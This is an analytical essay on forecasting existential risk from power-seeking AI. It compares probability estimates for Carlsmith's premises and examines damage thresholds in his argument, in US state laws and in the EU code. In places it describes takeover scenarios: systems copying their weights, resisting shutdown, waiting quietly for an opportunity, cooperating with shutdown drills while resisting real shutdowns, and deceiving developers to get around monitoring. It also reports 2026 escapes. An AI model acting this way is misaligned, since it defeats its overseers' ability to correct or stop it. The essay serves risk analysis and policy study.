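The damage threshold can't explain this gap. On Carlsmith's beliefs, 26 of the 100 futures in which premises 1 to 3 hold end in disempowerment, so even if all 100 passed the threshold, premise 5 would be 26%, and no other threshold could lower it to 5%. The superforecasters must either expect people to be much better at recovering or have a stricter idea of permanent disempowerment.

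Wallace and the superforecasters both give recoverable catastrophe a probability of about 24% if premises 1 to 3 are true. Under the same assumption, Wallace gives disempowerment 71%, while the superforecasters give it just over 1%. Comparing only their estimates for recoverable catastrophe would hide this disagreement.

Some individual answers are hard to interpret. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts because the answers depended on how Carlsmith defined strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them in the public spreadsheet. Another's entries were "0.01%" where the written review had no answer or something like "less than 0.5%". Such errors hardly affect a median, but they could change that person's estimates by a factor of 50.

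Carlsmith lowered his own confidence slightly in response. The arguments in the written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust the raw numbers on questions about 2070, since superforecasters' track record is mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. He also thinks premise 6 is largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill doesn't help much. These are fair reasons not to adopt the 5% outright. But premise 5 is an empirical claim about whether people would regain control, and the estimate of a group whose members had argued with each other for months deserves some weight there.

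### Do people's numbers obey the arithmetic?

Breaking a claim into steps shouldn't change its probability. Several of these forecasters estimated the same outcome in two ways, so we can check this.

| Forecaster | All six premises multiplied | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65%, overall view |
| Carlsmith | 5% | 5%, using three premises |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | About 2%, what he would have predicted |
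| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1%, estimated directly |

The six-step figure is lower than the overall estimate in three of the four rows. Kokotajlo's is about two-thirds of his overall estimate, while Garfinkel's and the superforecasters' are one-fifth of theirs. Carlsmith is the exception, but he wrote both versions of the argument and knew the first one's result when he wrote the second, so the agreement between his two figures isn't strong evidence.

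Soares warns of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides a claim into many steps, gives each a reasonable-looking probability, and gets a small product however likely the claim is. Both biases that Carlsmith named in his report contribute to it: people don't fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and they avoid very high probabilities.

Caution about giving high probabilities can greatly reduce the total. If someone should give each of six steps 95% but gives each 85% instead, the total falls from 74% to 38%, although no single answer looks far wrong.

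A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* took this further, arguing that someone could add dozens of true but pointless conditions, such as that the vacuum of space hasn't decayed and destroyed the universe. If a forecaster is too modest to give any of these more than 99%, ten of them lower the total by almost a tenth. The commenter suggested that people should be more willing to assign very high probabilities than very low ones in a chain like this, because giving a step 100% just has the same effect as leaving it out.

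Splitting one of Soares's answers has a similar effect. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gives the three premises of Carlsmith's short version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. If someone replaced the last step with premises 4, 5 and 6 and gave each 95%, the total would drop to 69%, and the chance of avoiding this catastrophe would rise from 23% to 31% only because the argument had more steps. He thought even 77% was a bit too low, partly because he hadn't properly allowed for the fallacy and partly because catastrophe could also come from scenarios outside the premises.

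Kokotajlo likewise said that his real view was more pessimistic than the product of his probabilities. Garfinkel thought the number of steps might have biased his overall estimate downward. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to this concern and was thinking about how to address it.

#### How the fallacy interacts with the threshold

Changing the threshold has opposite effects on premises 4 and 5, and these cancel exactly only if forecasters are willing to give whatever probabilities the threshold requires. Suppose a forecaster agrees with Carlsmith about all 100 futures but never gives a probability above 90%. At the $1 trillion threshold, she gives 65% and 40%, which correctly multiply to 26%. If the threshold is so high that only disempowerment passes it, premise 4 is 26% and premise 5 should be 100%, but she gives 90% for premise 5 and gets 23%. She also gets 23% if the threshold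 is so low that every future passes it, because she gives 90% instead of 100% for premise 4.

An intermediate threshold therefore distorts cautious forecasters' totals less, if they think recoverable catastrophes are common. It doesn't help anyone who agrees with Soares. He puts disempowerment at 95% or more if the earlier premises hold, and since a product can't be larger than either of its factors, premises 4 and 5 must each be at least 95% at every threshold. Someone who shared his beliefs but limited each answer to 90% would always get 81% for the two combined. His three-step version merges the two premises, so caution can lower the total only once there instead of twice.

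#### Other explanations for the gaps

The superforecasters' fivefold gap might not reflect anyone's mistake. Good Judgment took a separate median for each premise, and the product of those medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose there are three consistent forecasters. One assigns 10% to premise 4 and 90% to premise 5, a second assigns 90% and 10%, and a third assigns 20% to both. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 4%, so their median is 9%. Pairs like Aschenbrenner and the anonymous engineer, who reach similar products by dividing the probability between the premises in opposite ways, produce this kind of gap.

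A direct estimate can also be too high. People often find a detailed story more believable than the separate events in it, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, and writing out the steps is a standard remedy. Kokotajlo's 65% may also include routes to catastrophe outside the six premises. Lifland's probabilities for the premises multiply to 30%, and he separately put the total risk of existential catastrophe involving AI at roughly 35% to 40%.

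Lifland had a different complaint, that the structure encourages people to ask whether a particular AI system would disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which no developer can release a system that would. He compares this to a board game, where good players aim for a strong position rather than just trying to avoid losing on the next turn.

This can substantially change the probability of premise 5. Suppose people have a 90% chance of containing any one trillion-dollar failure. A forecaster who imagines a single disaster will assign premise 5 a probability of 10%. But if the underlying problem remains and five such failures follow one another, the chance of containing all five is only 59%, so the probability should be 41%. A low estimate for premise 5 could therefore reflect confidence that people can handle one emergency, with little thought about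 later ones.

Carlsmith agreed that reaching a safe state matters, but thought that asking about "win states" in general would bring in too many other issues, such as human misuse of aligned systems and disasters unrelated to AI. Participants in the discussions behind *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* thought Carlsmith's model was biased towards optimism because, in it, any one of several lucky breaks could bring about survival. They didn't want to replace it with a model in which survival needs everything to go right, because that would be biased towards pessimism. They recommended giving equal weight to the model's output and estimates from outside evidence.

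### Forecasts for more than one level of harm

Everyone who reviewed Carlsmith's report considered only one damage threshold, so their answers don't show how anyone's probability changes with the amount of damage. Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute used a better design and asked the same people about several levels of harm, but neither measured harm in dollars or isolated misaligned power-seeking.

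The first was a tournament in 2022 in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of catastrophe and of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, including AI, nuclear war and disease. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which is far worse than $1 trillion of damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert gave catastrophe 20% and extinction 6%, while the median superforecaster gave them 9% and 1%.

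Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives a rough equivalent of premise 5, the chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, kills everyone. This is 30% for the experts and 11% for the superforecasters. The experts' probability of catastrophe was about twice the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction was six times as high. Good Judgment's superforecasters differed from Carlsmith in the same direction, so the pattern may have as much to do with how superforecasters think about extreme outcomes as with AI.

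In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear and biological risks. General pessimism or optimism could also help explain why most of Carlsmith's reviewers gave high probabilities to both premises or low probabilities to both.

Very small probabilities deserve caution because people's estimates can depend on the format of the question. When the institute surveyed members of the public, asking about extinction in odds ("one in a million") instead of percentages lowered their estimates about a millionfold. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed opinions. Even a much weaker effect could change estimates as small as the superforecasters' 0.5% or Thorstad's overall 0.00002%.

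The second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the participants read, argued and looked for questions that might settle their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

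| Outcome | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| A broader class of severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The broader class included extinction, a major fall in population and very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group's estimate for existential catastrophe was more than 160 times the sceptics', but its estimate for the broader class was only a third higher than theirs.

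However, the second row covers a longer period as well as milder outcomes: 1,000 years instead of less than a century. The sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Much of the agreement could therefore come from the longer period rather than the lower severity. To separate these effects, the researchers would need both groups' estimates for the broader class of outcomes by 2100 and for existential catastrophe over 1,000 years.

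The broader class also includes outcomes that lowering Carlsmith's damage threshold wouldn't capture. For example, well-being could collapse because people used obedient AI systems badly, with no misaligned power-seeking. So the 30% doesn't imply that the sceptics would give premise 4 a similar probability.

The participants' explanations are more informative about premises 4 and 5. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI system, and about how well society would respond to the danger. Both questions bear directly on whether a costly failure would become permanent. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the observation that more intelligent species, including humans, have often driven less intelligent ones extinct.

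The sceptics were not persuaded by theoretical arguments for AI risk but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. One of the most informative questions the groups found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

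## Where else has the threshold been put, and what is each choice good for?

Other people who write about the danger of power-seeking AI have put the line somewhere other than Carlsmith's $1 trillion. Some leave it out, some keep the words "high-impact" without a sum, and American lawmakers have chosen $1 billion, a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure. Each choice suits some purposes better than others, and five questions help to compare them:

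- Can people see AI systems cross the threshold while there is still time to act?
- Does it divide the probability informatively, so that crossing it changes what a forecaster should expect?
- How many takeovers never cross it?
- Does it measure power, or only harm?
- Would two readers apply it in the same way?

No threshold can do well on all five, because an earlier warning usually carries less information. On Carlsmith's numbers, crossing $1 trillion in damage raises the chance of disempowerment from 26% to 40%. Crossing a threshold so low that 98 of the 100 futures pass it would raise that chance only to 26.5%. Crossing a threshold that only disempowerment can cross would raise it to 100%, but too late for anyone to use the information.

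### Leaving the threshold out

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) divides the argument into four claims: some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk, some of those will develop goals that conflict with human goals, some of these misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals, and this power-seeking will disempower humanity, which will be an existential catastrophe. The third claim sets no minimum amount of harm or power, so a system that hid one spare copy of itself for a minute could satisfy it.

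That suits a review of evidence, because researchers can look for small cases in existing systems without waiting for a disaster. Hadshar read the literature, interviewed six AI researchers and built a database of examples. In 2023, Hadshar found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking by AI systems, so the premise rested mostly on conceptual arguments and formal proofs. Some of the 2026 escapes are at least arguable examples, and someone repeating the review today might call the premise probably true.

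But this would hardly change the probability of disempowerment. Without a threshold, the last premise has to cover the whole escalation from something as small as a stolen password to human disempowerment, and Hadshar's review doesn't assess the evidence for that step. Hadshar does consider scale for one cause of misalignment, specification gaming, in which a system achieves the literal goal its designers set but not the result they wanted. Hadshar found strong evidence that this happens, but thought it unclear whether it would ever be extreme enough to threaten humanity.

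### "High-impact" without a sum

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines formal proofs of the kind Hadshar counted as support. Its version of the power-seeking premise, like the one in Thorstad's later paper, keeps the words "high-impact" but sets no monetary threshold.

Even without a number, the phrase helps Thorstad identify a mistake he calls "premise shifting", in which someone proves a weaker claim than the argument needs. Some of the theorems show that agents with many different goals would avoid being switched off or keep their options open. A reader could treat resistance to shutdown as a small case of power-seeking, which would be enough for Hadshar's premise but not for Thorstad's, because a system can resist shutdown without having much effect on anyone. A dollar figure would add little here, since none of these theorems predicts an amount of damage.

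The verbal threshold, "high-impact", can also include takeovers that a monetary threshold would miss. If AI systems quietly gained control of every government, most people would call that high-impact, regardless of the financial damage. But the phrase is too loose for forecasting, because forecasters can't safely combine estimates from readers who picture different disasters.

### One merged premise

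Carlsmith's three-premise version merges premises 4, 5 and 6, so it has no damage threshold. This means that no takeover is excluded for causing too little damage, and nobody can combine a probability for a small disaster with a probability for a large one.

Merging the premises also removes the need to draw a line between disempowerment and catastrophe. Aschenbrenner had to decide whether an AI system that takes over and runs the economy fairly well should count against premise 5 or premise 6. With the merged premise, he would only have to judge whether the result was bad enough to be an existential catastrophe.

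A probability for the merged premise leaves out recoverable catastrophes. Two forecasters might both give the premise 20%, although one expects a trillion-dollar failure in most of the other futures and the other expects none. The premise also doesn't describe any earlier event that people could watch for. The probability Carlsmith gave in November 2025 has the same limitation, because it was for the end result, the destruction of humanity's entire future.

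Carlsmith also warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. He found it "at least somewhat helpful" to compare his two versions, and the short one is probably most useful for cross-checking the longer one.

### The American laws

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or take more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

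- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with California's definition. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor has signed the amendment and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

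An earlier draft of California's bill also set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Dividing $1 billion by 100 gives $10 million a person, about the value that American regulators put on a life. With the lower threshold of 50 people, the law in effect treats each death or serious injury as equal to $20 million of lost property. At that rate, Carlsmith's trillion dollars would correspond to 50,000 deaths or serious injuries.

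Some failures would meet Carlsmith's threshold but not the legal one, even though the legal dollar figure is a thousand times lower. Suppose AI systems commit 2,000 separate thefts of $900 million each, without hurting anyone. The total is $1.8 trillion, which satisfies premise 4 because Carlsmith adds up the damage from all systems. None of the thefts reaches $1 billion, so none meets the legal definition. Conversely, a terrorist who used an obedient model to make a weapon could easily meet the legal definition, but this would be misuse and wouldn't count towards premise 4.

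Lawmakers and forecasters need a threshold for different reasons. Because the definition concerns a foreseeable risk, a company's duties begin before anyone suffers harm. In both states, large developers must publish an account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send officials a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. Premise 4 might exclude these models because of the word "deployed". A low threshold is sensible for lawmakers because a state can want companies to prevent a $1 billion failure without knowing whether it would lead to disempowerment.

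Both laws have a second, much lower threshold for reporting "critical safety incidents". A loss of control that injures one person qualifies. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Companies have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

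The deception rule is the closest either law comes to measuring power, because it concerns whether people can still control the model. It's also harder to apply than a monetary threshold. When OpenAI's agent reached the live internet in September 2026, readers could have disagreed about whether it had used deception to get around the developer's controls. Even those who agreed on that could still disagree about how much the incident showed about catastrophic risk.

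Carlsmith set his figure in 2021 dollars, but the laws don't adjust their $1 billion for inflation, so its real value falls as prices rise. California requires an annual review of which models and developers its law should cover, but not of the damage figure. If prices rise 2% a year, $1 billion will buy about half as much in 35 years as it does now.

### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has no monetary threshold for harm. Signatories must report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the kind of harm, even if they only reasonably suspect that their model was involved.

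| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produced, so a system that copies them to another computer may be able to run there. A company would have to report this under the code within five days of learning about it, even if the copy did no damage. The same event wouldn't count under Carlsmith's premise 4 until the copies had contributed to a trillion dollars of damage.

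A report on a serious incident must also cover any patterns that the company has detected and can reasonably connect to that incident. These can include data on "near misses", situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. Such reports therefore reveal some failed attempts, but only after a related serious incident. A damage threshold excludes failed attempts that people stop before they do much damage.

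The code treats loss of control as a separate risk that companies must assess in advance. It defines this risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists power-seeking among the possible causes. This definition measures power directly, but only people's power over one model, so losing control of a model that had no influence over anything else would still count.

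The code may be harder to apply than the American laws because so much depends on the word "serious". DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many terms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the code also leaves open the criteria for reporting. Two companies could therefore make different decisions about whether to report the same kind of incident.

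The next table judges the existing choices as thresholds for premise 4, which isn't what the lawmakers designed theirs for.

| Threshold | Visible in time? | Informative about disempowerment? | Takeovers that never cross it | Power or harm? | Applied alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Hadshar) | Yes, very early | Hardly | Almost none | Power | Fairly well, apart from trivial cases |
| "High-impact" (Thorstad) | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader | Few, if the reader counts lost control | Either | Poorly |
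| Over $1 trillion (Carlsmith) | Probably, unless takeover comes first | Yes | Some peaceful ones | Harm | Roughly |
| Merged premise (Carlsmith) | No | Doesn't divide the probability | None | Power, and the value lost with it | Roughly |
| California and New York, catastrophic risk | Yes | A little | Peaceful ones, and some made up of many small incidents | Harm | Well for money and deaths |
| EU code, serious incidents | Yes | A little | Some peaceful ones | Mostly harm | Poorly |

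### Several graded thresholds

A forecaster could estimate the probability of several levels of damage instead of choosing one. The table gives an example for someone who shares Carlsmith's estimates for $1 trillion in damage and for disempowerment. The other figures are invented, and every takeover is assumed to cause damage above all three dollar thresholds.

| Level | Futures that reach it | Share of those that reach the next level | Share of those that end in disempowerment |
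|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion | 90 | 72% | 29% |
| Over $1 trillion | 65 | 62% | 40% |
| Over $50 trillion | 40 | 65% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 26 | – | 100% |

Using several thresholds gives an early, weak warning and a later, stronger one. It would also show where people disagree, which a single threshold can't do. If two forecasters give similar figures for $10 billion but very different ones for $1 trillion, they disagree about whether people would stop a failure while it was still fairly small.

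The main drawback of a longer chain is that it makes the multiple-stage fallacy worse. A forecaster who shares Soares's beliefs but caps every answer at 90% would get 81% from premises 4 and 5, but only 66% from the four steps in this table.

She can avoid this by estimating the "futures that reach it" column directly. She then doesn't have to multiply anything, and the only rule is that the numbers can't rise from one row to the next. Insurers use a similar method to estimate the chance of losses above each of several sums, but they have records of past storms and fires to work from, and there are none for trillion-dollar AI failures. A forecaster might space her answers evenly because that looks reasonable, and the table would then seem to contain more knowledge than she has.

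Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, apply a graded approach to loss of control. They distinguish three degrees:

- "Deviation" causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that American officials use for national-level events.
- "Bounded loss of control" causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- "Strict loss of control" is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

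They chart 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm would be to interrupt. The severity scale puts $1.4 billion at 62 points and $555 trillion at 100. Those figures fit a logarithmic scale, which would put Carlsmith's $1 trillion at about 81. His recoverable catastrophes belong in the bounded category, but so do disasters that cost hundreds of times less, so the three degrees alone can't replace his threshold.

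Measuring persistence as well as severity is useful because a self-copying system that nobody can remove may last for decades but do little damage, and a scale of damage alone would rate it as minor. An attack that kills 50 million people before others contain it would be very severe but wouldn't last. Stix and colleagues use economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, so a peaceful takeover could score low on each. They also leave out human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain. If people lived on permanently under AI rule, the outcome would be neither containable nor extinction, and it isn't clear which degree it would belong to.

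### Power that people can't take back

A more radical fix would drop damage from the threshold. Premise 4 would then be true if misaligned AI systems gained power that people couldn't take back. Carlsmith discusses such cases near the end of his section on correction, but doesn't use them to set the threshold.

Existing definitions of "loss of control" differ too much to settle how strict the threshold should be. Stix and colleagues quote a US Senate bill whose definition includes a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, the phrase means that AI systems are outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". The first definition is almost as broad as Hadshar's premise, while the second comes close to premise 5. The European code's definition falls between them, since it doesn't imply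 that the loss is irreversible.

The table compares a test based on lasting power with two of the damage thresholds. It assumes that nothing larger follows each case.

| Case | Over $1 trillion in total | Over $1 billion or 50 people in one incident | Power people can't take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system steals $50 billion and people recover it all | No | Yes | No |
| Idle copies of a system survive every attempt to remove them | No | No | Yes, if any amount of power counts |
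| An attack kills 50 million people before others contain it | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI systems steal $900 million 2,000 times and keep half of it for good | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems make themselves indispensable to every government and can't be removed | No | No | Yes |

The advantage of this test is that a permanent takeover passes it by definition, however little damage it does. Take the earlier example in which 31 of 100 futures end in disempowerment, 5 of them with less than $1 trillion of damage. Suppose that in another 14 futures, AI systems permanently keep some power but people still run the world. Premise 4 then has a probability of 45%, premise 5 has a probability of 31 out of 45, or 69%, and the product is the correct 31%. With the $1 trillion threshold, the product was 26%.

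However, the test needs a minimum amount of power, or a few idle copies on forgotten computers would satisfy it. Power has no unit like the dollar. A forecaster could set the minimum as a share of the world's computing power, but this would leave out influence over officials and control of weapons. Carlsmith's attempt to define an AI takeover refers to "most" of the power or resources, which would be far too high a minimum for an intermediate step.

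It's also hard to tell whether people could take power back until they try. If a misaligned system is behaving well because it's waiting for a better opportunity, nobody has a reason to try. A company could run shutdown drills, but a system that recognised a drill might cooperate and then resist a real shutdown. Even after a failed attempt, people might disagree about whether regaining control was impossible or only too expensive.

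A softer test could borrow from the European Commission, whose code describes some harms as needing "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to put right. That would be easier to judge than whether a harm is impossible to put right. But containing the attack that kills 50 million people also takes extraordinary effort, so that attack might count under the softer test. Costly failure would then again be hard to distinguish from lasting loss of power.

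Under the strict test, the attack makes premise 4 false, although it would be one of the worst disasters in history. That threshold would be almost useless to a government preparing for emergencies. Carlsmith's 65% wouldn't apply under it, because one of his reasons for doubting premise 4 was that people have strong incentives to avoid failures costing trillions. Those incentives may be much weaker when AI systems gain power without costing anyone money, so forecasters would need to make a new estimate.

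### Why keep a rough figure?

Carlsmith warns that very exact premises can leave out relevant scenarios, and the American laws illustrate this. Lawmakers have good reason to be exact, because a company needs to know whether it must file a report. But the words "single incident" exclude the 2,000 thefts. New York also excludes any fall in the value of shares, so if an AI system ruined a trillion-dollar company without taking or damaging its property, the shareholders' losses wouldn't count.

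Lawmakers can tolerate these gaps because other laws cover theft and fraud, and they can amend the definition later. But in Carlsmith's argument, a gap in the wording of premise 4 lowers the final probability.

The word "say" before the trillion dollars makes the figure illustrative, so a failure that cost $700 billion could still count, as could a nearly bloodless seizure of the world's power grids. The figure still rules out the robotic police officer and a $5 billion fraud.

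This freedom makes readers' answers less consistent, but probably not by much. In the table of graded thresholds, 25 futures lie between $10 billion and $1 trillion, or about 12 for each tenfold increase in damage. If one reader took the threshold to be $500 billion and another took it to be $2 trillion, their answers for premise 4 would differ by about 8 percentage points. Without any dollar figure, readers with the same beliefs could give answers as far apart as 90% and 40%, as in the earlier examples. A rough figure therefore removes most of the inconsistency, and an exact one would remove only a little more.

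For forecasting the whole argument, Carlsmith's threshold of roughly $1 trillion in damage is therefore probably best, along with a separate estimate for takeovers that do far less damage. Graded thresholds are worth the extra work when people want to find out why they disagree, or when they expect to revise their forecasts as incidents happen. A power-based threshold would suit someone who thinks AI systems are most likely to take control peacefully, as long as that person can say how much power is enough to cross it.
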